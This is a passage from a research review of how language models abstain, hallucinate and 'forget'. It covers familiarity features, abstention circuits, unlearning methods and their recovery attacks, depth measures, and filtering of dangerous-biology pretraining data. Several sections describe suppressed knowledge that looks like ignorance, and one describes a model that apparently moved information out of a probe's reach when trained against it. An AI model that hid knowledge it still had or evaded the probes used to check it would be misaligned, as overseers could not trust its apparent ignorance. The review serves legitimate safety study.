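To test removal, they did the reverse, copying the known name's value to the unknown name and measuring how much of the difference disappeared. A feature that carried the whole difference would score 1 on both tests. They ran the same tests on a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states of known and unknown names, and on a set of grammar features that a model uses to choose between singular and plural verbs.

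| What they copied | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average-difference direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average-difference direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 grammar features | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Installing the unknown-name feature thus accounted for 3.4 of the 27.7 points. None of the four results for the two published features differs reliably from zero. The results for the grammar features show that the tests can detect a strong effect.

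Another experiment used things with two names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. The hidden state at the name therefore contains what the model needs to answer, but this feature alone doesn't supply it.

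The audit still supports the earlier claims that the features track whether a name is familiar and that a strong enough push on them controls abstention. But it undermines the idea that the model normally uses either feature as its switch for abstaining. The signal is probably spread over many features, since the broader directions gave stronger results. In Llama, installing the direction's value was nearly enough to make the model abstain on known names, but removing it from unknown names had little effect. Other parts of the network may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss. Gemma showed the opposite pattern.

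The low removal scores could also understate how much the model relies on the features, because Che and Li edited only one token. In a separate test on refusals to follow instructions, removing a refusal direction at one token and layer cut refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere cut them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction from all the weights, a similarly broad edit, so the audit does not contradict their result. The audit also does not affect their observation that attention to unknown names is weaker, because they made it without steering. Their claim that the features cause this difference does depend on steering, so it now needs a test at natural values.

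### Familiarity without abstention

Whether a model recognises a name can be completely unrelated to whether it declines to answer. A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested 12 models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented names. A probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real names from invented ones with a score of 0.86–0.93. A classifier given only the spelling scored 0.79, so part of the probe's success may come from how natural the names look.

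In some models, this signal is a matter of degree. Brzezinka compared the probe's score for each real name with its Polish Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the 11-billion-parameter Bielik, which its developers trained heavily on Polish, but only 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that the signal partly reflects how much text about a name the model was trained on. Bielik's accuracy also rose with page views, from 6% on the least-viewed tenth of names to 68% on the most-viewed tenth.

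Bielik had a more finely graded signal than Gemma-4-12B, but it did not decline once in 1,600 answers. The largest models from two of the other families never declined either. Gemma-4-12B declined 44% of the time on real names and 62% on invented ones. Its abstention depended only partly on knowledge, because it declined 52–64% of the time on real people but only 3% on cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about biographies.

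Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B with a familiarity direction, taken from the difference between its layer 30 activations for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" for famous athletes steadily raised the abstention rate from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" for obscure or invented athletes lowered it from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them.

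A separate direction at layer 44, nearly at right angles to the familiarity direction, distinguished the questions that Gemma declined from those it answered. Pushing the model's activations along this direction away from refusal cut abstention on unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing them towards refusal had no effect on famous ones. Among unfamiliar athletes, the familiarity signal barely predicted which questions the model would decline, whereas signals in the late layers predicted this almost perfectly. These results fit a process in which the middle layers register familiarity and later layers turn it into a decision, with other factors entering in between.

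Che and Li's objection applies here too. The push that produced 100% abstention was about 40% as long as the hidden state, much less than in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, but Brzezinka applied it at every position. Brzezinka accepts that the experiment does not show whether the model's natural familiarity signal influences its decision. The control is also weak evidence, because random directions at the same strength turned the output into nonsense.

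### The commit–abstain circuit

Hidden states can thus contain evidence against answering that has too little effect on the output. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how this happens in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They looked at the logits just before the first word of the answer and defined a margin,

Δ = (highest logit among words that begin an answer) − (highest logit among words that begin an abstention)

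A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, or "commit", and a negative margin predicts that it will abstain. The sign matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which means the likeliest answering word was about 26 times as probable as the likeliest abstaining word.

The team used 1,000 questions from each of three sets, all of which mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable one had the lower margin 81% of the time on average. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

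Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the team could divide the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks. To find which components mattered, they put an adjustable gate on each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They added pressure to close all the gates, then pressure to open them all. They labelled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. The two groups, which the team calls the commit–abstain circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of components.

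The components that push the model to answer tend to come earlier than those that push it to abstain. Whether the model ends up answering or abstaining, the contributions favour an answer until about 80% of the way through the network. In runs that end in abstention, the total then drops sharply. When the model wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% and drops too late. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards abstention is often too weak to overcome the push towards an answer that has already built up.

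One of their experiments fits this account badly. Removing the commitment-promoting components turned abstentions into answers in 31.7% of cases and answers into abstentions in only 3.4%, although it should have made the model abstain more. The team explains that these components also help the network distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This makes sense because the method selects components that contribute more on answerable questions, not ones that always favour an answer. "Commitment-promoting" is therefore a misleading name for at least some of them.

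Strengthening the abstention-promoting components to up to three times their normal level reduced wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but also raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used the circuit's individual contributions decided correctly whether to answer 81% of the time, 12 points more often than the models' own margins did. It also cut unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%. The network therefore contained information about whether to answer, but much of it was lost when the contributions were added together.

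The circuit seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which abstention is the default and familiarity overrides it. The conflict may come from differences between the models, since their developers train them to abstain in different ways and to different degrees. The questions also differ. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer, passages that do not contain the answer, and multi-step problems with a document missing. These test whether a model detects that a question is unanswerable or that its prompt lacks information. The circuit might behave differently when the model lacks a fact it could have learned in training.

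### Asking the model

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given person, film, city or song. The model favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the known-name feature made it favour "yes" slightly more.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, had models choose which of two names they recognised better. Combined, these choices ranked the names fairly accurately by how widely 36 models knew them (rank correlation about 0.83). An individual model's choices tracked how widely other models knew a name (about 0.6), but had almost no relation to its own record on the names it demonstrably knew. Li and Shi conclude that the models report how famous someone is, which they can pick up from the training text without access to what their own weights contain. The reports still had some value, because the models almost never preferred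 an invented name to one they knew.

### Why training rewards guessing

Pretraining gives a model little reason to abstain, because its task is always to predict the next word. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that a calibrated model will hallucinate at some rate even under ideal conditions. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that events it assigns a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. If it has learned only that someone is a professional athlete, it should spread its probability over several sports. When it writes a sentence naming the athlete's sport, it picks one and will often be wrong. Developers can reduce such errors with later training, but Kalai and Vempala note that this tends to make the model less calibrated.

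*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why models still guess instead of admitting ignorance after later training. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Developers who optimise their models for these tests therefore encourage guessing.

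A penalty for errors would change this. If each wrong answer lost c points, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should guess only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues argue for changing the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, because adding separate hallucination tests would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

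Some tests already count wrong answers separately from abstentions. One is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

H = (questions answered wrongly) / (all questions not answered correctly)

Suppose two models each fail to answer 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 600 and declines to answer the other 400, so its rate of wrong guesses on these questions is 60%. The second guesses wrongly on 50 and declines the other 950, so its rate is 5%.

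The formula leaves out right answers, so a hallucination rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the first model's answers are wrong. A low rate also does not show that a model knows a lot, or that it abstains only when it lacks the answer. A model that declined every question, including those it could have answered, would have a rate of zero.

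## Suppressed knowledge that looks like ignorance

A developer who wants a model to lack a subject can train a new model without the relevant text, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper method that fine-tunes a finished model to behave like a retain-only model, one trained without that text. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed three families of unlearning methods in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found that none strictly achieves this. The usual result is shallow ignorance, with much of the knowledge still in the weights.

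### Four training objectives

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, write the main unlearning methods as losses of the same form, with one term for the forget set, one for the retain set, and a number α that sets the balance between them.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of ordinary training. With a retain term added, it becomes gradient difference:

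loss = −(next-token loss on the forget set) + α · (next-token loss on the retain set)

The optimiser makes the forget text less probable while keeping the retain text probable. The first term has no lower bound. Cutting a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the total by 4.6, and cutting it from 0.01% to 0.0001% lowers it by 4.6 again, so training keeps reducing the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Without a retain term, this wrecks the model. According to Shankar and colleagues, reversing the sign moves the weights along a new path, rather than back along the one the original training took, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

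Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Then

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β) + α · (next-token loss on the retain set)

NPO penalizes the model for giving the answer, and the penalty shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was originally. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. With β at 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, this factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the whole answer is ten billion times less probable than before. NPO is therefore less likely than gradient ascent to wreck the model, but its effect weakens as the answer becomes improbable, whether or not any knowledge has been removed from the weights.

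A third method trains the model to say "I don't know":

loss = (next-token loss on "I don't know" as the answer to forget-set questions) + α · (next-token loss on the retain set)

The right answer doesn't appear in this formula, so it loses probability only because the refusal gains some. A variant called IdkDPO also penalises the original answer directly. The model is declining questions about facts it has learned, even though the output looks like abstention.

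RMU works on hidden states instead of outputs. At one chosen layer,

loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the hidden state of the model in training, h₀ is that of the original model, u is a random direction and c sets its length. In words, training moves the hidden states on forget-set text towards a meaningless vector and holds those on other text where they were. It changes only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers are exactly as they were, but on forget-set text they now receive a scrambled input.

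None of these losses measures whether the weights still store the fact. Training succeeds once the outputs, or one layer's hidden states, look right, which many settings of the weights can achieve. The optimiser starts from a model that has the knowledge and moves in small steps, so it will tend to reach a nearby setting that blocks the answer. Removing the fact would probably take a larger change. A loss that is already low also does not push the optimiser to remove the spare set of layers that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts.

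### Facts that return without being taught

By 2024, there was good evidence that suppressed knowledge can look like ignorance. Researchers, including Łucki and colleagues in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, gave unlearned models a small amount of fine-tuning and checked whether the lost knowledge came back. But fine-tuning on the forgotten material may simply teach it again.

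Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should not depend on which year the training text gave:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

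Here θ stands for the trained weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimated it. They chose facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided each set into five parts of 157. After applying unlearning to all five parts, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The retraining can undo a general suppression of knowledge, but it can't teach the facts in the fifth part. As a check, they gave the same training on invented birthdays to a model that had never learned them. It scored only 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, where guessing gives 25%.

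They measured the result as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. When unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still restored most of the forgotten dates.

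For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a brief fine-tuning run, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A rate that low is close to no recovery, because guessing among four options gives at least 25%. Facts learned in fine-tuning, such as those in TOFU, may therefore be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so success on TOFU probably overstates how well a method would work on real knowledge.

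Deeb and Roger also tried their test on facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. The test can still miss hidden knowledge if a method blocks each fact in a different part of the network, because unblocking some facts would not unblock the rest.

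### What the training changes inside

If the facts survive unlearning, something must stop the model from giving them. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by restoring parts of the original model. Unlearning could change the value vectors in the feed-forward blocks, the coefficients that set how much of each value vector a block adds to its output, or the information attention retrieves.

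The team made two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, unlearn ten familiar concepts each, using text from the models' own pretraining data or a replica of it. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in windows of five layers, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original model's logits after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

| What they restored | Recovery |
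|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 in one model and 0.4 in the other |
| Coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

The team concludes that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it. The first row supports this, since changes to the value vectors evidently did not cause the forgetting. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the restored coefficients come from a run of the original model and, by the last layers, reflect a nearly finished answer. The result shows that the unlearned model's last value vectors still work, but not that the model could still compute the right coefficients itself.

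Hong and colleagues also found that the models' answers to unrelated questions changed along with their answers about the target concepts. We would expect this if unlearning disturbs mechanisms that many facts share.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved that a model's last hidden state can still contain an answer when its output reveals nothing about it. The proof uses the fact that adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, if three words have logits of 3, 1 and 0, adding 5 to each gives 8, 6 and 5, which produce the same probabilities. So if the hidden state records the answer along a direction that the output matrix turns into an equal change in every logit, the answer has no effect on the output.

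More exactly, let S be the answer, R the hidden state, Z the next token and C the text so far. Let μ be the average position along that direction for each answer. Under some assumptions about noise,

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

N(μ) and Var(μ) both measure how far apart the answers lie, τ² is the random variation along the direction, and ε measures how unequally the direction affects the logits. When ε is 0, the output contains no information about the answer, no matter how much the hidden state contains.

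The theorem shows that this kind of hiding is possible, but not that unlearning produces it. Hong and colleagues found that unlearning barely changed the output matrix (its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.999), so the suppression in their models must have come mostly from earlier components.

The experiments in the same paper are more informative. For each layer, the team trained a probe, a new output matrix that produces the forgotten answers from the hidden states, on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. One question, from a benchmark of BBC news stories, was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks and several methods, the hidden states usually yielded more of the forgotten material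 than the outputs did.

How much knowledge seems to remain after RMU depends on the type of probe. RMU looked better at unlearning than its rivals on WMDP-Bio, with 31.2% on the multiple-choice questions compared with 42.5% for NPO, and earlier linear probes had found little in its hidden states. But a probe that wrote out answers recovered more from the RMU model than from the others. A model can therefore lose the ability to rank four options while its hidden states still contain enough information for a written answer.

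These probes could overestimate how much knowledge is stored in the models, because a probe may learn some of the facts itself if its training and test questions concern the same authors. Training the same probe on a retain-only model would show how much of the score comes from the probe.

### A small network with known contents

Nobody knows exactly where a language model stores a fact. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) therefore studied a network small enough to trace each piece of information. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features from those numbers. They trained it to stop outputting one feature, B, but keep outputting the other 15.

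With the compressing half of the network frozen, the output for B fell almost to zero. The team then restored a single number, the bias that sets how strong the signal for B must be before the output responds. This raised the network's score for distinguishing inputs with and without B from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored network still missed most cases, detecting B 35.5% of the time.

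After a different repair, the output for B was larger, but the model responded more strongly to inputs without B. A larger output alone therefore does not show recovery. The equivalent check in a language model would test whether the restored model also asserts false statements about the subject more often.

When training could also change the compressing half, the knowledge itself weakened. The strength of B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's own, weakened B just as much, because B's signal interfered with them. When the team set B to zero in the inputs during this training, its contribution did not weaken at all. Some of the weakened signal still remained. A linear probe scored close to chance, but a more flexible one scored 0.72 until the team added a little noise.

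The authors warn that their study does not show that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics. Its features were independent of one another, unlike facts in real text. But it does provide a clear case where some information remained even though the output did not reveal it and both a repair and a linear probe failed.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

The Unlearning Depth Score, published by Lee and colleagues in May 2026, measures how far unlearning reaches into a network as a single number. It compares three models: the full model, which was trained on everything; the retain-only model; and the unlearned model made from the full one. Each model receives a question and the right answer up to the token it has to predict. The score covers only the key phrase of the answer, such as a name or a birthplace, because a model can predict much of the rest from grammar alone. The procedure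 has four steps.

1. Run the full model and record the log probability it gives to the key phrase.
2. At one layer, replace its hidden states with those of the retain-only model, and let the full model finish the computation. The log probability drops by an amount that shows how much knowledge of the forget set the full model has at that layer. Repeat this for every layer, and ignore layers where the drop is 0.05 or less.
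3. Do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states.
4. At each layer, divide the second drop by the first and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Average these ratios, giving each layer a weight equal to its first drop.

For example, suppose the retain-only model's hidden states cause drops of 2.0 at one layer and 1.0 at another, while the unlearned model's cause drops of 1.0 at both. The ratios are 1.0/2.0 = 0.5 and 1.0/1.0 = 1, and the score is

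(2.0 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 1) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.67

The second layer looks like that of a model that never learned the fact, but half the effect remains at the layer that mattered more. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means no knowledge is detectable beyond what the retain-only model has.

This patching runs in the opposite direction from TULIP, which put a knowledgeable model's hidden state into an ignorant one. Here the unlearned model's hidden state goes into the full model, so the score can detect knowledge that the unlearned model's own later layers block. It can also detect knowledge in an altered form. In one model trained with IdkDPO, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80 for the phrase "historical fiction", while the depth score was only 0.21. The full model's later layers could still use hidden states that the output matrix could not decode directly.

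The team tested the depth score on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 20 authors as the forget set. It scored 0.971 at separating 30 models trained with those authors from 30 trained without them, the best result of 20 measures. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best. The team also tested the measures on 150 models unlearned with eight methods, and the depth score was the most stable overall when they compressed the models' weights or briefly retrained them. The 0.971 figure comes only from the 60 models with a known history, because nobody knows how much the 150 unlearned models have forgotten.

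With each method at its best overall setting, UNDIAL had the deepest effect (0.871), followed by AltPO (0.816), and no other method scored above 0.77. UNDIAL trains the model to copy the original model's predictions with the right token suppressed, and AltPO trains it to prefer plausible wrong answers. UNDIAL ranked only seventh of eight overall because it did poorly on tests of whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forget set. Plain "I don't know" training had the shallowest effect, at 0.251. In one model trained this way, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and descriptions.

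This ranking depends on the settings, which the team had chosen by criteria that did not include depth. When they added depth to the criteria, NPO's best setting used a higher learning rate and scored about 0.82 instead of 0.62.

A high score also doesn't show that the weights have lost a fact, because the method reads only hidden states. Suppose unlearning stops the early layers from retrieving a fact. The hidden states would then show no sign of the fact at any layer, even though the feed-forward blocks still held it. The depth score would be near 1, but the ignorance would be shallow by the definition used here.

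### J-Access and recovery

Whether such a measure predicts recovery is a separate question. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined it with a measure called J-Access. It uses the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a linear approximation of what the remaining layers do. The team asked questions that concern a forgotten author without naming them, and kept those where the model did not give the name. They then checked whether part of the name was among the lens's top ten tokens at any of several middle and late layers. If A is the share of questions where it was,

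J-Access = (A(unlearned) − A(retain-only)) / (A(original) − A(retain-only))

A value of 1 means the name is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in a model that never learned it.

Of 398 publicly released models unlearned on TOFU, 85% had more access than the retain-only model, and the median J-Access was 0.69. Across models, it agreed reasonably well with the depth score (rank correlation −0.72, negative because one measures what remains and the other what has gone). The two give quite different impressions of some methods, though:

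| Method | Depth score, best overall setting | J-Access, median of all settings |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 | 0.88 |
| AltPO | 0.816 | 0.75 |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 0.739 | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | 0.686 | 0.59 |
| RMU | 0.667 | 0.88 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 | 0.62 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.251 | 1.00 |

Some of the disagreement must come from comparing one setting with many. But after UNDIAL, the knowledge looks nearly erased in the first column and nearly intact in the second, which is a good reason not to rely on either number alone.

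To test recovery, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the retain-only model the same training and subtracted its gains. Models with higher J-Access recovered more (rank correlation 0.35) and needed fewer steps (−0.70). Among models that had passed the usual behavioural test, the correlation between J-Access and the amount recovered was only 0.18.

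J-Access was no better than chance at predicting which facts would return, with a score of 0.504. The team suggests that unlearning blocks a retrieval route shared by many facts, and that fine-tuning on a few of them reopens it for the rest. This fits the results of Deeb and Roger, and of Hong and colleagues.

### Training against the measure

If residual access predicts recovery, it is tempting to train a model to reduce it. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning loss, with three runs at each strength:

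| Strength of penalty | J-Access | Depth score | Share of facts revived by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more facts came back after fine-tuning. The model had apparently moved the information to where the lens did not detect it. The depth score, which the team did not train on, did not reflect this either, since it hardly changed while revival rose by a third. Very high and very low depth scores were better predictors. Among models unlearned with gradient difference or RMU, those that scored at least 0.97 revived at most 2.5% of facts, while those that scored 0.34 or less revived about 70–80%.

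Reisizadeh and colleagues had more success with a similar idea, called PARS. They trained probes to extract the forgotten material from several layers and trained the model to defeat them:

loss = (NPO's forget loss) + α · (retain loss) − β · (average loss of the best probes)

The probes adapt as the model changes, so moving the information to a new direction is not enough to hide it from them. On the news benchmark, the score for reproducing articles word for word was 26.8 after brief retraining on part of the forget set, compared with 41.5 for plain NPO. On TOFU, both methods scored 20.4 after retraining. The TOFU results don't support the claim of perfect forgetting in the paper's introduction. When the team sampled 64 answers per question, the leakage score was still 73.7, compared with 84.3 before unlearning.

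### Methods that claim erasure

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) is a stronger candidate. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, argue that most unlearning fails because it has no clear target, and they derive one from the model itself. They give the original model a passage on the subject under two introductions, one attributing it to an expert and the other to a novice, and compare its predictions. The new model then learns to match

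P(target) ∝ P(original) · (P(novice) / P(expert))^η

where η sets the strength. Suppose only two words are possible, and the original model gives the right one a probability of 0.6. With the expert introduction this rises to 0.8, and with the novice one it falls to 0.4. For η = 1, the right word gets 0.6 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.3 and the wrong one gets 0.4 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.2. After scaling so that they add up to 1, the target probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

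ELM reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on WMDP-Bio from 71.3% to 32.2%, while its score on MMLU, the general academic test, fell only from 63.7% to 61.6%. RMU left the same model at 46.2% on WMDP-Bio and did more damage to its general knowledge. ELM also lowered the WMDP-Bio score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 82.4% to 32.1%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, linear probes detected almost none of the targeted knowledge at any layer after ELM, and the hidden states returned to normal size from the middle layers on, which they did not do with RMU. An automated search failed to find text that would make the model answer a dangerous question, even after 5,000 steps.

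None of this shows that the knowledge has gone from the weights. RMU passes the same linear-probe test, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge it had supposedly removed. The search for a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not test how quickly the model would relearn. ELM trains a model to match the original model's prediction of how text by a novice would continue. A model could do this by learning to imitate a novice permanently, which would be acted ignorance. Gandikota and colleagues themselves warn of a false sense of security, because a model could retain harmful knowledge that their measures do not detect.

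Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. Their method finds a direction in the feed-forward layers that responds to a particular person, suppresses it, and then trains the model to behave this way permanently. They report "true erasure" in four of nine models, meaning that the model names the person in at most 5% of its answers and gives the name little probability in the first few tokens. Both criteria concern the output. The training also directly penalises the probability of the name, so we would expect a low value whether or not the knowledge survives.

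### What would count as proof

A failed attempt to recover knowledge cannot prove erasure, because a better attempt might succeed. Deeb and Roger saw this with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much knowledge from the protected model as they got by fine-tuning the original.

Their definition of removal suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train many small models on text that differs only in the answers to arbitrary questions, such as whether an invented organisation dates from 1948 or 1949. They would then apply unlearning to those answers and check whether someone with full access to the weights could tell which version a model had learned. If the best available methods for telling did no better than chance, that would be strong evidence of removal, although only for facts and models of that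 kind.

The most convincing evidence that a large model is ignorant of a subject would be that it meets the dispositional definition and relearns the subject no faster than a retain-only model. The test would need to cover knowledge from pretraining, use many training settings, and measure recovery on facts outside the retraining data. Researchers should also examine the hidden states with measures not used in the unlearning, since a model can learn to satisfy a measure used in its training.

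No unlearning method described here has passed such a test on knowledge from pretraining. Running it properly would require training a retain-only model of the same size, and unlearning is attractive because it avoids that expense.

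## Ignorance produced by filtering the training data

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge, and traces of that knowledge tend to survive. Data filtering avoids this by removing text on a subject before training begins. The main study of the method is *Deep Ignorance*, which a team from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published in 2026. The team trained language models from scratch with and without text related to dangerous biology, then tested them on WMDP-Bio. This gave them a retain-only model for comparison, which most unlearning research cannot afford. The pretraining runs cost $476,000 in total.

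### A keyword list and a classifier

The team had to sort about 410 million web documents with little computation. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected as a stand-in for dangerous biology. A large language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, and the team discarded terms that were too common in other biology papers, leaving 6,178. The filter flagged any document that contained two or more of these terms.

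A small classifier could then restore harmless documents that had failed an earlier check. The team trained it on almost 200,000 labelled examples, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that it would recognise the subject outside scientific prose. They set it to reject a document if any part had more than about a 1% probability of being on the subject, so it still erred towards removal.

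All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, first 500 billion of web text and then 50 billion of higher-quality text with more science in it. The two main filtered models were filtered differently only in the second phase. In the first phase, the keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million, for both models. In the second, the "strong filter" again used only the list and removed 9.36%, while the "weak filter" added the classifier and removed 4.96%. The filtered models repeated a little text to reach 550 billion tokens. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering would have added less than 1% to the computation.

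### Chance on one test and not on the other

The model page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists the scores before any fine-tuning. The last two rows show unfiltered models with Circuit Breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
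| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Circuit Breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 54.1% |
| Circuit Breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |

Guessing gives 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio. In the fill-in version, the model never sees the four options together. The team computes a separate score for each answer a,

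score(a) = (1/n) · Σ log P(next token of a | question and the answer so far)

where n is the length of the answer, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. On this test, the filtered models fell to about chance. On the multiple-choice test, they stayed around nine or ten points above it.

The team's explanation is that the options themselves contain clues. On the full WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest option scores 46%, and three larger models that saw the options without the questions scored 50–55%. The team therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, and the multiple-choice column covers the remaining 868. The strong-filter model scored 49% on the dropped questions and 35% on the rest. Some clues surely remain, because a question stayed in the test if any of the three models missed it. The fill-in version prevents a model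 from comparing options.

This evidence is convincing but limited, because the fill-in test is also less sensitive. The unfiltered model, which had read all the relevant text, scored only 11 points above chance on it. A filtered model could therefore have learned a little about the subject and still scored 25%. A model might also use general biology to rule out options, and the filters left much of that in the training data.

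Another possible explanation for the low scores is that the filter removed exam-style text and left the models unfamiliar with the format. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, which it had also filtered. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them hardly changed.

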